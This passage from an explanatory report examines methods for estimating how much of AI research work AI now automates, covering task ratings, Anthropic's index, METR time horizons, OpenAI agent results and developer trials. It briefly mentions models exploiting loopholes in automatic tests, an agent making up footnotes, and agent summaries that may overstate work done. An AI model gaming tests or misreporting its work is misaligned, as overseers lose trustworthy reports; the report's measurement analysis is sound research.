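- inference reliability, which means keeping the models that serve users stable and fast enough.

Each subcategory is divided into individual tasks. The authors split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They also divided tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a method for the later stages of training, more finely because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

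Dividing research into narrower tasks makes it easier to see what AI cannot do. But if every task counts equally, splitting the tasks AI cannot do also lowers the share that AI can automate, as in the example of the researcher's five tasks. Epoch AI considered grouping the tasks by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

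The authors gave each task a rating for how much they think current AI automates it:

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Sometimes helps to look things up, brainstorm or polish text | The same work in the same way |
| 2 | Assists | Makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better | Drive most of the task and review everything |
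| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The scale combines how much of the work AI does with how closely people supervise it. People usually supervise less closely as AI does more, but an engineer may let AI write nearly all the code for an experiment and still read every line because a mistake would waste an expensive training run. One rater could reasonably put this task at level 3 and another at level 4.

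As an example of the calculation, suppose now that AI has completely taken over only plotting, one of the five tasks in the researcher's 40-hour week. Plotting (2 hours) is at level 5, investigating crashes (4 hours) and writing code (6 hours) are at level 4, designing experiments (10 hours) is at level 3, and interpreting results (18 hours) is at level 2.

| Threshold | Share by count | Share by time |
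|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 100% | 100% |
| Level 3 or above | 80% | 55% |
| Level 4 or above | 60% | 30% |
| Level 5 | 20% | 5% |

Anyone who says that AI has automated 60% of this researcher's work and anyone who says 5% can both be using the same ratings.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and would like researchers to correct them. It hopes that a better version of the list could produce a trend to extrapolate, but notes that nobody knows which tasks AI has to automate before research speeds up dramatically. Some tasks may disappear, such as writing memos to summarise findings, because AI systems may have other ways of informing one another. Future AI might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research, which a list based on current work would miss. Epoch AI therefore regards the list as a supplement to benchmarks and time horizons.

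### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, along with measures of how people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary by a Korean developer community, contrasts the index, which measures how the company makes its models, with capability tests, which measure what a finished model can do.

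Anthropic built the index from records of its work, including Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It mostly used its own models to rate the work, whereas Epoch AI wrote a list of tasks and rated each from general knowledge. Because the records show what people and AI systems did, the index measures use rather than capability. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down, so the index could fall without Claude becoming less capable.

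Sampling tasks from work records also affects how much weight each kind of work gets. If every sampled item counts equally, the weight depends on how often that work appears in the records rather than how long it takes. An hour spent fixing a broken run may leave dozens of messages, while an hour spent thinking about a puzzling result may leave only one.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area. The average level is the sum of S(1) through S(5), where S(k) is the share of work at level k or above. S(1), S(2) and S(3) are each between 0.9 and 1, S(4) is 0.26, and S(5) is zero, so the average level is between 2.96 and 3.26.

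| Way of calculating the share | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL3 ("collaborates") or above | More than 90% |
| Average level divided by 5 | 59% to 65% |
| AL4 ("leads") or above | 26% |
| AL5 ("autonomous") only | 0% |

All four results come from the same ratings. The intermediate estimate of 59% to 65% assumes that each step on the scale adds one fifth of full automation, which nothing in the wording of the levels supports. The step from "not used" to "marginal" may save almost no time, while the step from "collaborates" to "leads" may save a researcher most of a day. Converting levels into hours saved requires further evidence about each level.

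The 0% also depends on how strictly the raters read the top level. Epoch AI allows a little human involvement at level 5 and applies the scale to single tasks, so automatic recovery from a routine crash could qualify. According to Mint, Anthropic's version requires AI at AL5 to identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement, which is more than most individual tasks cover.

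A threshold can also exaggerate change. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across pieces of work, and the curve's width stays the same. If 90% of the work is above level 3 and 26% is above level 4, the average is about 3.7. If only 1% is above level 4, the average is about 2.8. On these assumptions, the average rose by about 0.9 of a level in six months, while the share that Claude led rose 26-fold. Much of the work would have been just below the threshold in February.

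The August result is at least close to what the two most optimistic participants in Owen's interviews predicted. They expected that by 2029 agents would carry out experiments from a description, which resembles level 4. Two years after the interviews, one company rated about a quarter of its research and engineering work at that level.

Outside checks on the index are limited so far. PyTorchKR mentions a workshop in which outside experts looked for flaws in the proposed measurements. It says outsiders would need a common method to verify the index, as well as a check of the judging model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

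METR has since examined a different question, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic staff told METR's researchers that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This fits an index with most work at AL3 and none at AL5, but it doesn't independently confirm the index, since both accounts come from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

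Raj notes that Anthropic intends to keep publishing the index. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November 2026 that within weeks the company would publish a separate report on the speed of its progress.

### The ZGCM-1 team's ratings

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a much smaller project, in which the ZGCM Team, from two institutes in Beijing's Zhongguancun district, trained a language model with about 7.4 billion parameters. Each researcher directed groups of AI agents, which processed data, ran experiments, managed the computing cluster and evaluated the model. The agents shared a store of tested scripts, workflows and notes on past bugs.

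Nine core contributors then each rated AI's autonomy in 11 categories of work. They rated it higher in experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. This order resembles the one from Owen's interviews, in which monitoring and prototype engineering seemed easier to automate than high-level planning. Owen's interviewees were making predictions in 2024, while the ZGCM contributors were describing a project they had just finished, so the agreement is some evidence for this order.

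The team used its own scale, so a 4 from its contributors does not mean "leads" in Epoch AI's sense, and their average cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26%. Deploying a 7-billion-parameter model is also a much smaller job than keeping a service with millions of users running.

Disagreement among the nine raters helps show how uncertain each rating is. But all nine worked on the same project with the same agents, and they had an interest in showing that their way of working succeeded. If they were all too generous, averaging their ratings would not remove the error. Statistically, the ratings are also closer to 11 observations than to 99.

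### Errors in the ratings

A rating on Epoch AI's scale describes how people do a task now, and someone who watches them work can check it. Critics of task ratings can point to the weak record of earlier methods, but those tried to predict what would happen in the labour market. Owen reports that ratings of task features and comparisons between tasks and patents explained perhaps 1% to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation.

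Errors in subjective ratings matter less when they cancel out. If a rater is typically off by one level on each of sixty equally weighted tasks, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the average is typically off by only about 0.13 of a level (1 divided by the square root of 60). If the rater is one level too generous on every task, the average is off by a whole level.

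A threshold share is even more sensitive to this kind of error. If the judge in Anthropic's index rated every task one level too high, everything it placed at "leads" would belong at "collaborates", and the true share at AL4 would be zero. If it rated every task one level too low, the true share would exceed 90%.

Occasional errors also distort the share. Let p be the true share at AL4 or above, and m the measured share. Let e₁ be the fraction of lower-level work that the judge wrongly puts at AL4, and e₂ the fraction of AL4 work that it wrongly puts lower. Then:

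m = p(1 − e₂) + (1 − p)e₁

Solving for the true share gives:

p = (m − e₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

If m is 26% and both error rates are 10%, the true share is 20%. If e₁ is 20% and e₂ is 10%, the true share is about 9%. If the judge never wrongly promotes work to AL4 but misses 20% of the work that belongs there, the true share is 32.5%.

The measured share in February was below 1%, so the judge can hardly have promoted more than about 1% of the lower-level work by mistake. If the same judge rated both months with equal reliability, the true share in August was at least about 25%. This estimate is less certain if work at "collaborates" had moved closer to the boundary by August, because borderline cases are easier to misjudge.

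Using Claude to rate Claude's work raises further doubts. The judge may share the errors of the model that did the work, and it may have to rely on an agent's summary, which could overstate what the agent did. It also cannot see what researchers work out in conversation or on paper. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

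The practical argument for using Claude is that people could not read a large company's work records every month. Human raters also have biases, especially about how much their own judgement contributed. They could, however, rate a few hundred randomly chosen items without seeing Claude's ratings. This would provide estimates of both error rates, which the formula could use to correct the published share. Running the same sample through another company's model would show whether the result depends on Claude.

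### Estimating the weights

Epoch AI's scale measures how much of a task AI does, not how much of a researcher's week the task takes up. Owen had already named measuring the time spent on research tasks as a natural next step. A task's share of working time is:

w = (number of times per week × hours each time) / total hours per week

An estimate needs both how often each task is done and how long it takes. Suppose that in a week a researcher checks the logs of training runs 50 times, for two minutes each time, and designs two experiments, spending five hours on each. Checking logs accounts for 96% of the times the researcher does either task, but only 14% of the time spent on them. Mouchel and colleagues convert survey answers about frequency into shares of working time, which has this weakness if the tasks in an occupation differ greatly in length.

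Time diaries provide both numbers, but researchers have to keep them for weeks, and rare decisions may not come up at all. Computer logs take less effort to collect and are more detailed, but they record which programs are open more reliably than when someone is thinking. In a survey, researchers can divide 100 points between tasks according to the time they spend on each, which takes minutes but relies on memory. The best design is probably to survey everyone about the whole list of tasks and use diaries from a few people to correct the survey results.

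Missing weights do less damage than one might expect if they have nothing to do with how automatable a task is. Let b be each task's weight divided by the average weight, so that b averages 1. Then:

weighted share = unweighted share + covariance of b and a

If long and short tasks are equally automated, the covariance is zero and the weighted and unweighted shares are equal. For example, if the unweighted share is 26% and each task is scored 0 or 1 for automation, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.44. If the weights' standard deviation equals their mean, a correlation of 0.3 between weight and automation adds 0.3 × 1 × 0.44, or about 13 percentage points, which raises the weighted share to 39%. A correlation of −0.3 gives a weighted share of 13%.

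The interviews suggest that the sign of this correlation depends on how tasks are weighted. Coding and monitoring were time-consuming and relatively easy to automate, so weighting tasks by time should raise the automatable share. High-level planning took little time but mattered a great deal, so weighting them by value should lower it. Better time diaries would establish how many hours AI could free, but not how much those hours contributed to the research.

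### When the work itself changes

A share can change because AI does more of each task or because the mix of tasks changes. With the old weights and scores marked 0 and the new ones marked 1, the total change splits exactly into two sums over all tasks:

change in share = Σ w⁰(a¹ − a⁰) + Σ (w¹ − w⁰)a¹

The first sum measures the change in automation with the old mix of work held fixed, and the second measures the change in the mix. An index based on a fresh sample of work records each month measures the total of the two.

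The distinction could matter a great deal at a company with many agents. Suppose people lead 99 units of work and AI leads one. AI then adds 34 units of experiments that nobody would have run before, while people keep doing the same work. AI now leads 35 of 134 units, or 26%, but it has not taken over any of the people's work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Some of their work was probably of this kind, but the published share does not show how much.

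The extra experiments may still speed up research, but usually less than proportionally, because researchers tend to run the most promising ones first. Amdahl's law does not apply to the 26% in this example, because people still spend as many hours on their part as before.

Fully automated tasks can also disappear from the records. Once AI makes every plot, people may stop mentioning plotting, and the estimated share of automated tasks can fall because plotting is no longer in the sample. New human tasks, such as checking agents' work, enter the sample and lower the share further.

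A fixed list of research tasks gradually stops resembling the work researchers do, but results from a new list are hard to compare with earlier ones. Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem when people start to buy different goods, and they can price either last year's basket or this year's. An automation index can use both methods. Every few months, raters would score a fixed list with its original weights and a new sample of tasks. A widening gap between the two results would indicate that the work is changing faster than AI is taking it over.

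### Tasks that AI takes over in chains

The weighted sum treats tasks as separate, but people often give AI several consecutive steps at once, so they need to check only the final result. This can make it worthwhile to give AI steps that nobody would give it individually.

Suppose a piece of work has k steps, each of which takes a person h minutes. AI completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and a person needs c minutes to check the result. If it is wrong, AI starts again. AI gets all k steps right with probability p^k, so it needs 1/p^k attempts on average. Handing over the chain saves human time if:

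c / p^k < k × h

If each step takes a person 30 minutes and checking the AI's result also takes 30 minutes, handing over a single step never saves time, however reliable AI is. A chain of four steps would take a person 120 minutes without AI. If AI succeeds on 90% of steps, it completes the chain correctly 66% of the time, and checking takes an average of 46 minutes, including rechecks after failed attempts. Handing over the chain saves time once the success rate per step exceeds about 71%. As that rate rises from 70% to 75%, the automated share of this work jumps from zero to 100%, while someone who rates the steps one by one sees only a small improvement.

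Letting AI do a whole chain can also save time when AI does one of the steps badly. Suppose AI succeeds on 99% of attempts at the first, second and fourth steps, but on only 60% at the third. Handing over the third step on its own would take 50 minutes of checking, while a person could do it in 30. But if a person does the third step, they must still check AI's work on the first two, and they must also do the fourth by hand, since a single step is not worth handing over. This takes about 91 minutes in total, compared with about 52 if AI does all four steps.

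These savings depend on the final check staying short. If checking four steps takes 120 minutes, handing over the chain adds more time than it saves. Chains should form sooner in coding than in research design, because one quick test may reveal a bug in a program, while a flaw in an experiment's design may take days to find.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If AI completes each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, it completes all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. A team could therefore rate every step at level 4 and still be unable to let AI lead the project.

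Work records deal with part of this problem because they show which chains people hand over. The rater must still decide whether a chain counts as one item or several. If AI leads one chain of four steps and people do six other steps, AI's share is 1/7, or 14%, when the chain counts once, and 40% when each step counts. Weighting by the time a person would need avoids this difference, but someone must then estimate how long people would take to do work they no longer do.

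## Estimates from benchmark results by task length

Benchmarks can help estimate the share of work AI can automate without asking anyone to rate how far AI has automated a task. Testers give AI a set of tasks and record which ones it completes. If they also know how long each task takes a person, they can fit a curve relating AI's success rate to task length. They can then average that curve over the lengths of the tasks that fill researchers' working hours to estimate the share of that work AI can automate.

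### From a time horizon to a share of work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the main source of such curves. METR gives each AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. For most tasks, it also pays skilled professionals to do the same work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

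These two horizons determine the whole curve. Let T be the time a person needs, and h₅₀ and h₈₀ the two horizons. The chance of success is:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h₅₀)^k), with k = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀/h₈₀)

The parameter k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 4 appears because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has four successes for every failure. The expected share of work that AI completes is the usual weighted sum, where the score for tasks of length T is p(T) and the weight w is the share of working time spent on tasks of that length.

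In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, k is 0.83. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers spend 20% of their time on 1-hour tasks, 40% on 8-hour tasks and 40% on 40-hour tasks.

| Task length | Share of working time | Chance of success | Contribution to expected share | At least 80% success? |
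|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 91% | 18 points | Yes |
| 8 hours | 40% | 64% | 26 points | No |
| 40 hours | 40% | 32% | 13 points | No |

The expected share is about 57%. But if researchers only hand over tasks of a length at which AI succeeds at least 80% of the time, the share is 20%.

The estimated share stays at 20% until the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours, then jumps to 60%. If the horizon doubles every four to six months, growing from 3 to 8 hours takes six to nine months. A real mix would contain tasks of every length, so the share would rise more smoothly.

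Weighting tasks by count instead of time would raise the expected share to 83% and the share that passes the 80% bar to 77%, because 40 of the 52 tasks in 200 hours of this mix take one hour each.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% horizon in this example is at the edge of what METR can measure. The success rate for 40-hour tasks is an extrapolation. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon still 3 hours, success on 40-hour tasks would be 47% and the expected share 64%. The share with a success rate of at least 80% would still be 20%.

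Some research tasks, such as monitoring an expensive training run, need more than 80% reliability. The fitted curve implies a 99% horizon of just under four minutes, but METR does not report horizons at that level. Measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What a success rate means for a single task

An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

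A team that knows which tasks AI can do can therefore safely hand over some long ones. With GPT-5, it could have handed over about a third of its two-hour tasks, even though requiring an average success rate of 80% at each task length would have excluded all of them. But the AI would fail at some short tasks every time. Repeated attempts also help less than the average success rate alone would imply. If failures were independent, a second attempt would raise a 50% success rate to 75%, but with GPT-5's pattern of failures, no number of attempts could raise it above about 67%.

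Expected success also overstates the working time that AI saves, because people have to check the output and redo the failures. If checking reveals every failure and takes 10% as long as doing the task by hand, the researchers in the example save 47% of their hours rather than 57%. If checking takes 40% as long, handing over the 40-hour tasks no longer saves time, because AI succeeds on only 32% of them. The researchers would then do those tasks themselves and save 20% of their hours overall.

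### Success by task length across occupations

METR's curve comes from technical tasks with automatic scoring. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied tasks from nearly the full range of American occupations. They selected tasks from the O\*NET catalogue on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these, they produced one or two concrete examples that a model could answer in text, and gave each example to five models from a set of 41.

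Workers experienced in the tasks then made more than 60,000 ratings. They estimated how long each task takes a person and scored the answers from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached this level, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. For computer and mathematical occupations, the fall was similar, at 0.29. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase.

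The best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The table applies this curve to the invented mix of research tasks, assuming 70% success at 1.5 hours:

| Task length | Success on the curve for Claude Mythos Preview | Success on the curve from Mertens and colleagues |
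|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 66% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 61% |
| Expected share of work | 57% | 65% |
| Share of work with at least 80% success | 20% | 0% |

The expected shares are fairly close even though the curves are very different. On the flatter curve, AI is moderately useful at every task length but reliable at almost none. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models reached 80% success only on tasks that take up to about five minutes.

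They considered several explanations for the difference from METR's results. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten a curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think a difference in the tasks is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug, while many office tasks have several acceptable ones.

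The format of the study may also have contributed. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. The result of a 40-hour task in these data therefore fits on about two pages. Training a model and working out why it failed does not fit this format, so METR's curve is probably the better guide to research engineering.

The slope also affects how fast progress appears. In this study, the task length that AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but the curve is so flat that an improvement of about six percentage points makes that length ten times longer. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that trend continues, the best models would produce usable answers to 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because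 growth in computing power may slow.

### OpenAI's results on its own research tasks

OpenAI has published results for tasks that its researchers give to coding agents during their normal work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI sorted the agents' activity using Epoch AI's framework and found that they rarely did high-level planning.

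eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the preceding six months, OpenAI's agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Their success rate without help was therefore less than half of their overall success rate on these tasks. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of tasks were uncertain, for example, a published success rate of 50% could mean that the agents succeeded on anywhere from 40% to 60% of all tasks.

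In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeeded without help, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) summarises:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures help to choose between the two slopes. The tasks in the lower row are about twice as long as those in the upper one. Starting from October's 46%, the slope that Mertens and colleagues found would predict 44% success on the longer tasks, and the slope of the curve for Claude Mythos Preview would predict 32%. The actual figure was 35%, so OpenAI's research tasks are more like METR's tests in how success falls with task length.

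METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a success rate of about 81% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours and 70% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI's agents did much worse on real work several months later, even though the company had newer models of its own by then.

Success rates also varied greatly between tasks. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of the training runs they monitored, 35% of those they launched and 25% of the coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks that experienced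 researchers at OpenAI could complete in hours or days.

None of these percentages is a share of all research work, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over a fraction d of tasks of some length and agents succeed on a fraction s of those, the share that AI could do lies between:

d × s and d × s + (1 − d)

With s at 46% and d at one half, the share of tasks that agents could complete is between 23% and 73%. It is 23% if agents would fail every task that researchers kept for themselves, and 73% if they would succeed at all of them.

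OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may also explain part of the rise since March. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks grew from 26% to 72% of delegated work, overall success would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The overall success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

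### Unpublished research questions

OpenAI's tasks are mostly parts of projects that people planned. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not find the answers online, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was built for.

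The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to the web and to processors for its experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including setting up and repairing their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

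The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

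The agents automated all of the engineering but produced no publishable paper, so the share again depends on the unit of work. The division of work looks similar at OpenAI. According to Infobae, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas and models with helping to implement them. One of these researchers, however, credited the company's coding agent with key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

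Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The rejections are also roughly what a time-horizon curve would predict. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and for a 500-hour project, the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, extrapolated far beyond its measured range, gives about a 5% chance of success. The rejections alone therefore don't show that research is harder for AI than other work of the same length. Stronger evidence for that is that the agents had money and time left and did not use them to improve weak experiments.

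### Correcting for the differences between tests and real work

Test designers choose tasks that a computer can score and that anyone with the right skills can start without background knowledge. METR says this affects its results in three ways. Its human testers resemble new employees or freelancers, and probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Its tasks come mainly from technical fields, and time horizons differ widely between fields. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

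Automatic scoring also lets an agent pass without doing the task properly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that exploit loopholes in tests. METR searches for such cases and rescores them by hand, but a scoring program can still accept code that a colleague would send back for revision.

Task length can be misleading on its own. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February experiment in which a staff member asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. METR has found that time horizons for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures.

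A correction for these differences needs at least three parts:

corrected share = g × q × (w₁p(mT₁) + w₂p(mT₂) + … + wₙp(mTₙ))

- m is how many times longer a test task is than a real task of the same difficulty. It covers missing context and messier work.
- q is the fraction of results that would pass an automatic test and that the person responsible would also accept.
- g is the fraction of working time that goes to tasks someone could hand over in the first place. It excludes, for example, the time that researchers spend agreeing with other teams on who gets computing power.

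Changing only m already makes a large difference to the worked example:

| m | Expected share | Share with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 20% |
| 4 | 35% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% |

OpenAI's results suggest that m may be near the bottom of this table. On METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, success falls to 46% at about 19 hours and to 35% at about 34 hours. OpenAI's agents had the same success rates on real tasks of 2 to 4 hours and 4 to 8 hours, respectively, so the real tasks were about as hard as test tasks six or seven times as long. This comparison is crude because the models differ and researchers had chosen the real tasks. OpenAI's figures also describe success in actual work, so they already include some of the effect of q, and multiplying by a separate q would count that part twice.

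Even a well-measured correction for one kind of work would not apply to the rest. Agents at OpenAI were about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring a training run as at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The correction can also change over time. Companies can train AI most easily on tasks that can be scored automatically, so results on tests may improve faster than results on real work. But agents that can read a company's documents and past experiments may gain some of the context they lack, which would reduce m.

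A company could measure the correction properly by drawing a random sample of its research tasks, including those that researchers would normally keep for themselves. Someone familiar with each project would estimate how long the task takes, an agent would attempt it, and the project's owner would decide whether to use the result. The company would then run the same agent on METR's tests. Trials with human developers need no correction because they measure how much faster people do real work with AI.

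## Estimates from measured and reported speed-ups

Researchers can also work out how much AI has automated from how much faster people work when they use it. The evidence comes from trials, records of finished work and surveys. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift of U corresponds to a share of:

f = 1 − 1/U

In hours, this is:

f = 1 − T₁/T₀

Here T₀ is the time a fixed set of tasks takes without AI, and T₁ is the time with AI. A measured speed-up, unlike a rating or a test score, already reflects the time people spend writing instructions, checking AI's output and redoing the tasks it fails.

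### When the formula misleads

The formula gives the share of working time that AI saves, which can differ from the share of tasks it takes over. If AI halves the time each task takes and a person still takes part in all of them, U is 2 and f is 50%, but the share of tasks that AI does alone is 0%.

Bottlenecks make the estimated share depend on what is timed. Suppose a project has two days of coding followed by an eight-day training run. If AI halves the coding time, the uplift on coding is 2 and the implied share is 50%. But the whole project takes nine days instead of ten, which is an uplift of 1.11 and an implied share of 10%.

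The formula also assumes that more of one task cannot make up for less of another. If tasks can partly replace each other, a smaller share of automation is enough to produce the same uplift. The table applies the CES formula given earlier, which assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks:

| Uplift | Share with no substitution | Share with ρ = −2 | Share with ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 14% | 7% |
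| 1.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 37% |
| 12 | 92% | 81% | 56% |

Finally, AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If building it takes 10% of the working week and AI doesn't speed up anything else, the week's output would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). The formula then gives a share of 74%. But AI hasn't taken over any of the academic's earlier work, and the academic probably wouldn't have built the website without it.

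The increase in the value of someone's work is a better measure than the time they save, but value is harder to observe. Trials avoid part of the problem with measuring time saved, because people choose the tasks before they know whether they may use AI.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

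The formula gives a share of −19% for this trial, which is impossible. Amdahl's law assumes that people hand over only work that AI speeds up, but these developers often used AI where it slowed them down. They used tools from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. The trial is still important evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

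METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | −19% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 18% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4% |

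Both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

When developers hold back such tasks, a trial can miss most of the effect. Suppose a developer spends 30% of their working time on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and AI has no effect on the rest. AI then saves 27% of the developer's time, but if the developer submits none of the fast tasks, the trial measures no saving. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers included those who use AI most.

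The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the results are likely a lower bound. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is only weak evidence of a large gain, because developers in the first trial also liked the tools that slowed them down.

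METR could instead assign each developer to work either entirely with or entirely without AI, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same tasks, but these would no longer be the developers' own work.

### Time savings in coding transcripts

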